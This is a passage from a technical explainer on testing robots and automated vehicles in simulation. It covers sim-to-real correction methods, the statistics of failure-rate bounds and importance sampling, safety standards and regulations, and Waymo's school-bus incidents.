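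About 95% of the simulated failures also happened in reality, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. Half of the 60 noise patterns failed in simulation, so these rates imply that nearly half of the patterns that passed in simulation sent the real rover off course. All 60 came from a search for harmful noise, so simulated passes in ordinary conditions would probably be more reliable. The result is still a reason to include some simulated passes when choosing which tests to repeat on the real robot.

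### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester who runs some scenarios both ways can use the differences to correct the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method for this called SureSim. The tester draws a large set of scenarios, simulates all of them, and picks n at random to repeat on the real robot. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, which is Y for a real run and f for a simulated one. The estimate of the real average is

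average of f over all the scenarios + average of (Y − f) over the n repeated scenarios

Suppose 760 simulated scenarios have an average score of 0.70. The tester also runs 60 of them on the real robot, where the score is 0.10 lower on average than in simulation. SureSim then estimates that the robot's real average score is 0.60. It also calculates a confidence interval, which is wider if the simulator is poor but still valid.

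How wide it is depends mainly on how much Y − f varies from one scenario to the next. A simulator that scored every scenario exactly 0.3 too low would be easy to correct. One that was too high in some scenarios and too low in others would not be, even if its average was right. If the real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

variance of (Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

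This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the tester would get a more precise estimate by using only the real scores.

In the SureSim experiments, simulation replaced more real trials when simulated and real results were more closely correlated. In one experiment, a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to handle other toy kitchen objects. The researchers used real results for 60 objects, each from five starting positions, and up to 700 extra simulated objects. The correlation was 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed roughly 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow without simulation. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, the saving was about 20%. When the researchers left out the starting position that the second policy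 found hardest, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

More simulations help only up to a point, because they can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. For the second policy, the researchers added up to 50,000 simulations, but the interval practically stopped shrinking after 5,000. An interval 0.16 wide can distinguish a good policy from a mediocre one, but it is far too wide to measure rare failures.

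The method also assumes that all the scenarios come from the same distribution. The extra objects in these experiments came from online libraries, so the researchers could meet this condition only approximately. Scenarios found by searching for failures don't meet it, because the search selects difficult ones.

Few developers of testing agents can make such a correction yet. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, finds that most results for agents that write code come from simulation alone. It recommends that every report state whether the researchers ran paired real trials, and how many.

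### RoboBuilder: robots that passed in simulation and then had to work

A simulator's mistakes matter especially in a search for good designs, because the search tends to favour designs that benefit from them. A search for failures tends instead to favour scenarios in which the mistakes make the robot look worse. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, measured how well designs found in simulation work on real robots. Four AI coding agents designed small robots from toy-style bricks, gears, motors and sometimes one type of 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a ramp, a gap, a wall or a rope, at one of three levels of difficulty. The robots had no sensors and followed a fixed sequence of motor commands.

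The agents ran 16,427 simulated trials of 12,774 different designs. The researchers built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and tests.

The first version of the simulator used published data about the parts. None of the first 15 designs that passed in it crossed the real obstacle in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of place. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the agents, then asked the researchers for measurements. They found, for example, that a pin simulated as resisting a twist of 24.5 N mm resisted only 4.5 N mm. The agent also compared the simulation with videos of the real runs and adjusted the physics. It kept a change only if the change also worked for a second set of videos, which it had not used to make the adjustment. The new simulator correctly predicted nine of the ten runs in that second set.

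In the main experiment, 57 (66%) of the 86 designs that passed in the new simulator also crossed the real obstacle. The share was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle level and 42% at the hardest. These figures measure capability rather than safety, because a robot succeeded if it got across in any of up to three attempts. A safety test would have to fail a robot that went wrong even once.

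The researchers then sent each failure from the two easier levels, along with the videos, back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator before redesigning the robot. After one round, failures at these levels fell from 18 to 5, and the share of designs that worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%. The agents were solving a problem they had already seen, so the 93% doesn't apply to new designs. The researchers didn't measure how much of the gain came from correcting the simulator and how much from watching the robot fail. Testing new designs in the corrected simulators would help answer that.

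For the single-obstacle tasks, Nehme and colleagues built only designs that had passed in simulation. The 66% therefore shows how often a pass was wrong, but nobody knows how many of the rejected designs would have worked. The only hint comes from another task, in which each agent designed one robot for all ten obstacles and the researchers tested it on every real course, whatever the simulator had predicted. The four robots crossed 5, 3, 6 and 5 obstacles in simulation and 6, 2, 5 and 6 in reality. The simulated count was off by one for each robot, but the errors cancelled out, so both totals are 19 out of 40.

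## What do thousands of passed runs say about the chance of harm?

The warehouse robot may still be dangerous after 10,000 tests without touching anyone, even if the simulator is accurate and every verdict is right. A robot that hits somebody once in 50,000 encounters, on average, has about an 82% chance of getting through 10,000 without hitting anyone. A clean result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

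Let p be the probability that the robot fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A robot with a failure rate above this bound would pass all n runs less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

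| Clean runs | Failure rate could be as high as | At 10,000 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30 failures a day |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3 failures a day |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 1 failure every 33 days |
| 11,000,000 | 0.00000027 | 1 failure a year |

The robot may be far safer than the bound of 0.0003, but 10,000 passed runs can't prove it. If one contact in ten injures somebody, three contacts a day would mean about two injuries a week. One failure in 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.00047.

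Eleven million runs are within reach of a simulator. At ten seconds each, 100 machines could finish them in about 13 days.

### The same arithmetic on the road

Road tests are much slower. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

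It takes fewer miles to demonstrate the rate of a more frequent event. American drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to demonstrate that rate. A lower standard of proof also reduces the miles needed. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

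These figures assume a perfect record. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Precision depends on the number of failures observed, so a safer car must drive more miles before its fatality rate can be measured as precisely. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many such cars are on the road. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but they would be sharing the road with the public before anyone had the evidence.

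One objection is that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem argued that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence before the vehicle operates. He added that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

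Suppose two engineers believe that a robot fails either once in a million encounters or once in 10,000. Before testing, one gives the worse rate a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. After 10,000 clean runs, Bayes' rule lowers the first engineer's figure to 4% and the second's to 27%. They still disagree after seeing the same runs only because they began with different knowledge or assumptions about the design.

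### Why passing edge cases doesn't give a failure rate

The 3/n bound holds if the runs are independent, each situation comes up as often in the tests as in deployment, and the simulator is accurate. A member of the same mailing list read the RAND figures as requiring about a million miles to match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving.

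Edge cases written from prompts break this condition by design. Suppose a robot passes 10,000 edge cases written by an agent, but none includes a pallet wrapped in clear film. If the robot's camera misses such pallets and the robot meets one in every 1,000 encounters, the real failure rate is at least 0.001, more than three times the supposed bound. Failures among such edge cases can't be converted into an accident rate either.

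A robot that passes hard tests may still fail easy ones, so using hard tests doesn't necessarily make the bound too cautious. Situations don't all lie on a single scale of difficulty. The wrapped pallet isn't hard for a person, and an agent looking for difficult scenes may never propose it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare cases alone.

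Ordinary conditions can account for 90% of the crashes and still be less dangerous per mile than rare ones. If 99% of driving took place in ordinary conditions, the remaining 1% would account for 10% of the crashes and be about 11 times as dangerous per mile. The robot has to be tested in both, and the tester has to know what share of the robot's work each represents.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists unrealistic behaviour, motion and frequencies among the biases of existing simulated safety tests. Its system looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users, which should make the simulated crashes more lifelike. But crash records alone can't show how often a situation leads to a crash, because they leave out the times the same situation ended safely.

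### Why 25,600 episodes can count as 1,000

Independence between runs is also easy to lose. In the York experiment with the circular room, Hodge and colleagues ran each of 512 layouts 50 times, for a total of 25,600 episodes per method. All 50 episodes of a layout have the same obstacles in the same places, so their results tend to be similar.

Let N be the total number of episodes, m the number per layout, and ρ the correlation between two episodes of the same layout. For estimating an average success rate, the episodes carry as much information as this many independent runs:

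N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the result is 25,600/25.5, or about 1,000. If all the episodes had been clean, the bound on the failure rate would have been about 0.003. A tester who counted every episode as independent would have claimed 0.00012, which is 25 times lower. (The formula is only approximate for a clean result, and the York robot in fact failed in about a fifth of the random episodes.)

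A correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, not a York result. With an overall success rate of 80%, it would mean the success rates of individual layouts had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. The researchers could calculate the real value from the scores they recorded for each layout.

Running each layout 100 times would barely help, because the 51,200 episodes would still be equivalent to only about 1,014 independent runs. Running 25,600 independently drawn layouts once each would give 25,600 independent runs. Because the York robot chooses its actions partly at random, running 50 episodes of a layout does show how often the robot fails in it. If a robot and simulator always do the same thing in the same scenario, repeats add no information.

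Whole layouts can be related too. When an agent rewrites a scenario that the robot had trouble with, the new versions keep most of its features, so 20 versions of one blind corner may provide little more evidence than one. Counting files, even only distinct ones, therefore overstates the evidence.

### Weighting dangerous encounters by their frequency

Testers can run dangerous encounters far more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling, and it works only if they know how common each encounter is both in deployment and in the tests. Each run receives a weight w:

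w = probability in deployment / probability in the tests

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. Suppose a worker steps out very close to the robot in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the tester uses 500 of 1,000 runs to simulate that situation.

| | Worker steps out at short range | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters in deployment | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
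| Share of tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of one run | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Failures | 200 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.00004 | 0 |

The robot failed in 20% of the tests, but its estimated failure rate per encounter is 200 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.00004. At 10,000 encounters a day, that is one failure every two and a half days. Ordinary sampling would need about 8 million runs, rather than 1,000, to measure this rate with the same precision.

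The estimate depends directly on the assumption that workers step out in 1 in 10,000 encounters. If they step out ten times as often, the failure rate from these encounters is 0.0004, or four failures a day. The 1,000 test results would not reveal the mistake. The frequency has to come from warehouse records, and those are uncertain too. If the operator logged 100,000 encounters and found ten of this kind, the true frequency could plausibly be half as high or almost twice as high, and the estimate of harm would change with it.

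The right-hand column omits a larger uncertainty, which comes from the ordinary runs. If just one of the 500 ordinary runs had failed, it would have added about 0.002 to the estimate, 50 times the contribution of all 200 dangerous failures. Even 500 ordinary runs without a failure show only that the ordinary failure rate is below about 0.006. The figure of 0.00004 is therefore the chance of harm from one known danger, and the tester needs many more ordinary runs to estimate the rest.

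### Importance sampling in simulated traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends importance sampling from problems like the warehouse example, which has two kinds of encounter, to traffic, where many vehicles make decisions several times a second. The researchers started with simulated vehicles that drive like those in recorded traffic, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The rest of the time, all the vehicles drive normally.

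Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, which in one experiment removed 99.3% of the time steps. The weight of each test is the product of the weights of its moves. A cut-in with a probability of 0.001 in normal traffic and 0.5 in the test traffic multiplies the weight by 0.002.

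In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests in normal traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in the test traffic, roughly 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in normal traffic but an average of 91,000 in the test traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was smaller for 25 km trips, about 940 times.

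The check could only be rough, because even 234 million tests in normal traffic imply only about 37 crashes, which left the reference rate uncertain by around 30%. A higher crash rate in the test traffic also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. When the network was trained a different way, the crash rate rose steadily during training, but the resulting estimate was too low.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on two tracks while feeding it virtual traffic. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. Using a real car removed errors from simulating brakes and tyres, but the other drivers were still simulated.

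The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of tests in their simulated normal traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving, but the crash-rate comparison doesn't test that argument. Errors in the traffic model also multiply. If a crash requires three unusual moves and the model makes each one half as likely as it really is, the crash counts for an eighth of what it should.

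The test traffic must also have some chance of producing every situation in which the car could crash, because the estimate leaves out any situation that never occurs in testing, however common it is on the road. The study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for medical robots and aircraft, but they demonstrated it only for driving, where large records of normal behaviour exist. Using it to test robots in a warehouse or kitchen would first require comparable records.

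Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that training driving software on near misses, both simulated and real, together with crash data can improve safety by up to 90%, which is a best-case figure.

The Michigan researchers have also turned the method into a test that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on a version of Autoware and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers give a ratio of about 1,600 for reported crashes, or 800 with unreported crashes included, which doesn't change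 the conclusion. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 episodes and 936 hours of running time on cloud servers.

Crashes every 330 miles are frequent enough to measure without importance sampling, since ordinary simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result is useful for evaluating Autoware, but it doesn't show how well the method works for a car nearly as safe as a human driver, the kind of car for which testers need it most.

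### What coverage measures count

Coverage measures compare the tests with a list of things they ought to contain, so a tester can see which situations the runs included. A low failure rate doesn't show this. Liu and colleagues use a list of driving skills, such as following another car or responding to a cut-in, and test each one at several levels of risk. Autoware had 6 of the 14 skills on the list. This result is easier to act on than a crash rate because the developer can see where to start.

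For scenarios with parameters, a common measure is the share of pairs of values that appear together in at least one run. The warehouse table has ten parameters. With five values each, they form 9,765,625 combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each run includes 45 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all.

Testing every pair of parameter values can miss the collision worked out at the beginning, in which the robot braked as hard as the floor allowed. That collision required top speed, the slipperiest floor and the shortest view together. With five evenly spaced values for each of these three parameters, this is the only one of the 125 possible combinations that ends in a collision, and a set of tests could cover every pair without including it. Testing every combination of three values would include it, but requires at least 125 runs.

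Even full coverage is little guide to the failure rate, because a combination counts as covered after a single run. If the robot fails 10% of the time in that combination, it still has a 90% chance of passing. Coverage also includes only the parameters on the list, so it won't show that the tests left out a worker who walks backwards pulling a trolley.

Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no absolute measure of coverage, because it looks for dangers that nobody has listed. They judge how varied its layouts are by watching runs and by checking the spread of scores such as the length of the shortest possible route. A wide spread shows that the layouts differ in difficulty, but not that they include every kind of danger.

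### Estimating failures that no run has shown

A tester can learn something about undiscovered weaknesses from how often the known ones recur. Suppose a robot has 100 separate weaknesses and each causes a failure in 1 in 10,000 runs, so the overall failure rate is 1%. In 10,000 random runs, about 37 of the weaknesses will show up exactly once, 26 more than once, and 37 not at all.

The tester sees 63 types of failure and doesn't know that 37 others exist. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next run will reveal a new type:

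chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

Here that is 37/10,000, or 0.0037, which matches the combined rate of the 37 hidden weaknesses. This works because we can remove any one of the 10,000 runs and treat it as the next one. That run would show a type absent from all the others only if the type had occurred once, which is true of 37 runs.

Like the 3/n bound, the estimate assumes that runs are independent and that situations come up in them as often as in deployment. If an agent writes variations of every failure it finds, types seen once quickly become types seen many times, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the agent hasn't explored anything new. A tester can avoid this by calculating the estimate from a random set of runs that excludes the agent's variations.

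The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If every collision at a slightly different speed counts as its own type, as small differences did in *Teach-to-Crash*, nearly all types will occur once and the estimate will be far too high. If "hit something" is a single type, the estimate will be close to zero after two collisions. A set of runs without any failures also gives zero, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no failure types left to find. The estimate covers only how often new types would appear, and one of them may be much more harmful than any seen so far.

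### Why a repaired robot needs new tests

If the developer repairs all 63 weaknesses perfectly and runs the same 10,000 scenarios again, the robot will pass every one. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate should be below 0.0003, but the 37 hidden weaknesses are still there and the real rate is 0.0037, about 12 times the bound. The rule fails because the scenarios are no longer a random sample for this robot. The developer has repaired every weakness they expose, so the robot was certain to pass. In 10,000 new scenarios, the same robot would fail about 37 times.

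After a repair, the robot may have memorized the old scenarios or become worse at something it used to do well. Rerunning those scenarios is still worthwhile because it shows whether the repair worked in them and whether an earlier fault has come back, but the results can't be used to measure the chance of harm.

To get a measurement, the tester can set scenarios aside before development starts and keep them from the developers and any agent that helps with repairs. The tester has to set aside whole families of scenarios, because otherwise a held-out blind corner may be just a slightly wider version of one in the training set. Similarly, a developer who trains a car on near misses from one traffic generator would learn more by testing it in simulated traffic from another source.

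Held-out scenarios become less informative when a developer reuses them to choose between versions of a robot. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 held-out scenarios and plans to release whichever version passes them all. Each version has a true failure rate of three in 1,000 encounters, and different versions fail in different scenarios. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing every scenario, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 64%. The developer would then release a robot that is no better than the other 19. Simulation has an advantage over road testing here, because a program can generate 1,000 new scenarios in minutes to retest the chosen version.

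Strictly, the count of clean runs must restart after every software change, because the earlier runs tested a different version. Even a small update would then discard a lot of evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work on adjusting the calculation for changes to a car or its use, but a developer who relies on old runs has to justify the assumption that the change created no new weaknesses. The developer can test that assumption directly by running new scenarios, with each type appearing as often as it would in deployment. Held-out edge cases generated by an agent can show whether a repair also works against unfamiliar dangers, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate unless their frequencies in deployment are known.

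## What do safety standards and regulators accept from simulated tests?

Simulated runs rarely prove a failure rate on their own, but they can support part of a safety case, the structured argument for a robot's safety. A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence could support or refute each. For the warehouse robot, the broad claim might be that it can carry loads of up to 200 kg among people on foot in one building and will injure fewer of them than the hand-pulled trolleys it replaces.

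| Smaller claim | Evidence it needs | What simulation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The building stays within the operational design domain | A survey of floors, lighting and traffic | Nothing |
| The developers know the main hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records, searches for failures | New failures to add to the list |
| The robot stops in time at blind corners | Braking tests, and runs with many combinations of speed, load, floor and view | Most of the combinations |
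| The simulator predicts stopping distances well enough | The same runs in simulation and on the real robot | Half of each pair |
| A separate safety system stops the robot if the policy fails | Tests on real hardware with deliberate faults | Early tests of the logic |
| The operator notices new dangers and acts on them | Logs, an incident procedure, a person in charge | Replays of incidents |

Simulation contributes most to the claim about blind corners, since nobody could send a real worker into the robot's path thousands of times. But those runs are weak evidence unless the claim about the simulator also holds. A hazard report like the one from the York experiment supports the claim that the developers know the main hazards, but until somebody repairs the robot, it also counts against the claim about stopping. An assessor also has to look for missing claims. The table has no claim about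 a load falling off, so even perfect evidence in every row wouldn't establish the broad claim.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics the case must cover, including the tools used in testing, but doesn't require a vehicle to pass a particular test or drive a set number of miles. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be how often workers step out at short range, because the earlier estimate of harm depended on that frequency.

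### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation, such as a working camera blinded by glare. Broken parts and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The same division works for the warehouse robot, although it isn't a road vehicle.

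| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker steps out in good light and the robot stops | Glare from a loading door hides the worker from the camera |
| Unknown | A combination nobody has tried, which the robot would handle | A pallet in clear film, before anyone notices that the camera misses it |

When a search discovers the pallet scenario, the scenario moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, but the discovery alone doesn't make the robot safer. The scenario becomes known and safe only after the developers improve the camera software or the operator keeps such pallets out of the aisles, and new tests confirm that the change works.

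Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can count only the known ones, so a search that finds new hazardous scenarios raises the count before any fix makes the robot safer.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles. Developers have to specify what a trained component must do, justify the data they train and test it on, argue that the result is safe enough, and plan how to monitor it after release. Generated scenes used for training or testing need the same justification as recorded ones. A developer relying on 300,000 generated scenarios, most of them in clear daylight, would have to explain why that balance suits the places where the car will drive.

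### How regulators judge a simulator

European regulators have had detailed rules for this since August 2022, when the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible, which the regulation breaks down into five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can represent, and what risks come with using it;
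- accuracy: how closely its results match measured data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle's operational design domain and the assessment in question.

A simulator can be credible for one question and not for another. If its stopping distances for the warehouse cart matched measured ones on dry and wet floors, an engineer could use it to study braking, but the match would not show whether its camera images depict clear film correctly. Evidence that a simulator is credible also doesn't show that the scenario or the pass rule is sound.

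The regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the authorities have to judge the manufacturer's safety argument and the quality of the tests.

The United Nations rules follow the same approach on a larger scale, calling for several kinds of evidence, or "pillars". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists virtual, track and real-world testing, along with a safety case and monitoring after release. Simulation can cover many combinations of conditions, track tests can show how real tyres and sensors respond in a few of them, and public roads can produce situations that nobody anticipated.

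### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It voted twice on the same requirements because countries belong to two separate agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no force there until each country writes it into law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), requested public comments on the draft in January.

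An official of the UN working group behind the first global rules for self-driving cars told AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft also required the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

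Neither requirement comes with a fixed list of scenarios to pass. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

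Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Proposed guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs would let them do this in simulation if the simulator can represent the scenario. Simulated runs could therefore replace some physical tests of a self-driving car, but no manufacturer could gain approval through simulation alone.

Officials are still working out how far to extend this to other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a workshop in May 2026 favoured starting from the text on automated driving, but participants still had to agree on safety margins, uncertainties and levels of credibility, which determine whether a simulated margin of 5 cm counts as a pass.

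ISO/PAS 34506, published in October 2026, may help with part of this. The specification sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. It covers the environment as a whole, not the validation of individual models inside it, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2026). A developer still has to check the tyre or camera model separately.

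### Rules for arms, warehouse robots and humanoids

Robots outside traffic fall under different rules, none of which has an equivalent of the credibility scheme for cars.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots | Published |
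| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance, including humanoids | Draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Adopted; applies from 20 January 2027 |

Where a robot arm may touch a person, ISO 10218-2 limits the force and pressure of the contact. These limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. An installer checks that the contact stays within them by placing a measuring device in the path of the real arm. Simulation can help the installer choose which contacts to measure, for instance by finding the pose in which the robot's elbow moves fastest towards someone's chest, but there is no general provision for replacing the measurement with a simulation.

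The warehouse robot would probably count as a driverless truck. ISO 3691-4 requires a physical test of how such a truck detects people, using cylinders in its path. One is 70 mm across and 400 mm high, about the size of a lower leg. The manufacturer would have to run this test however many workers it had simulated. But the test is narrow, because a robot that stops for a cylinder on an open floor may still be going too fast at a blind corner. Simulation could cover such situations in the safety case.

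Humanoids have no finished standard of their own. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry. Humanoids also pose a practical difficulty, because one that loses power falls over, perhaps onto a person, whereas a warehouse cart can stay where it is.

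ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. Manufacturers could use simulation to study thousands of falls, but they can't know what evidence about falls the standard will accept until the text is final.

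The EU Machinery Regulation has the force of law, unlike the ISO standards. It requires manufacturers to assess risks and keep technical documentation, including test results, but doesn't prescribe one test method for every machine. Simulated runs can form part of that documentation. An outside body must assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether this phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale. Whether an outside assessment is needed also depends on the robot's design. If a policy only chooses routes and a conventional scanner stops the robot near people, the policy may not perform a safety function.

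### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, the regulator mostly acts after cars are on the road, through investigations and recalls. Its files on Waymo, the robotaxi company with the world model described earlier, show how a failure can appear in a system that has already driven many miles.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it close to the children getting off. The summary of the federal investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

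Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, the software could treat a car waiting behind or beside a bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road. This behaviour appeared only with the new release.

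Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and wrote a fix. After validation that the filing describes as successful, the company installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists 12 citations, all from before the rollout ended, and no collisions. It doesn't describe how Waymo validated the fix, so readers can't tell from it whether the company simulated these encounters or, if it did, what the simulator got wrong.

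*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by early December and 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. The district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

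A test that short could easily miss a rare fault, and an empty parking lot leaves out the traffic that might affect the car's decision.

In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which hadn't yet determined the cause. A simulation in which the assistant always gives the right answer couldn't reproduce this event, however accurate its roads and buses were. The system under test would have to include the assistant, the wording of the question and the picture the assistant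 sees.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

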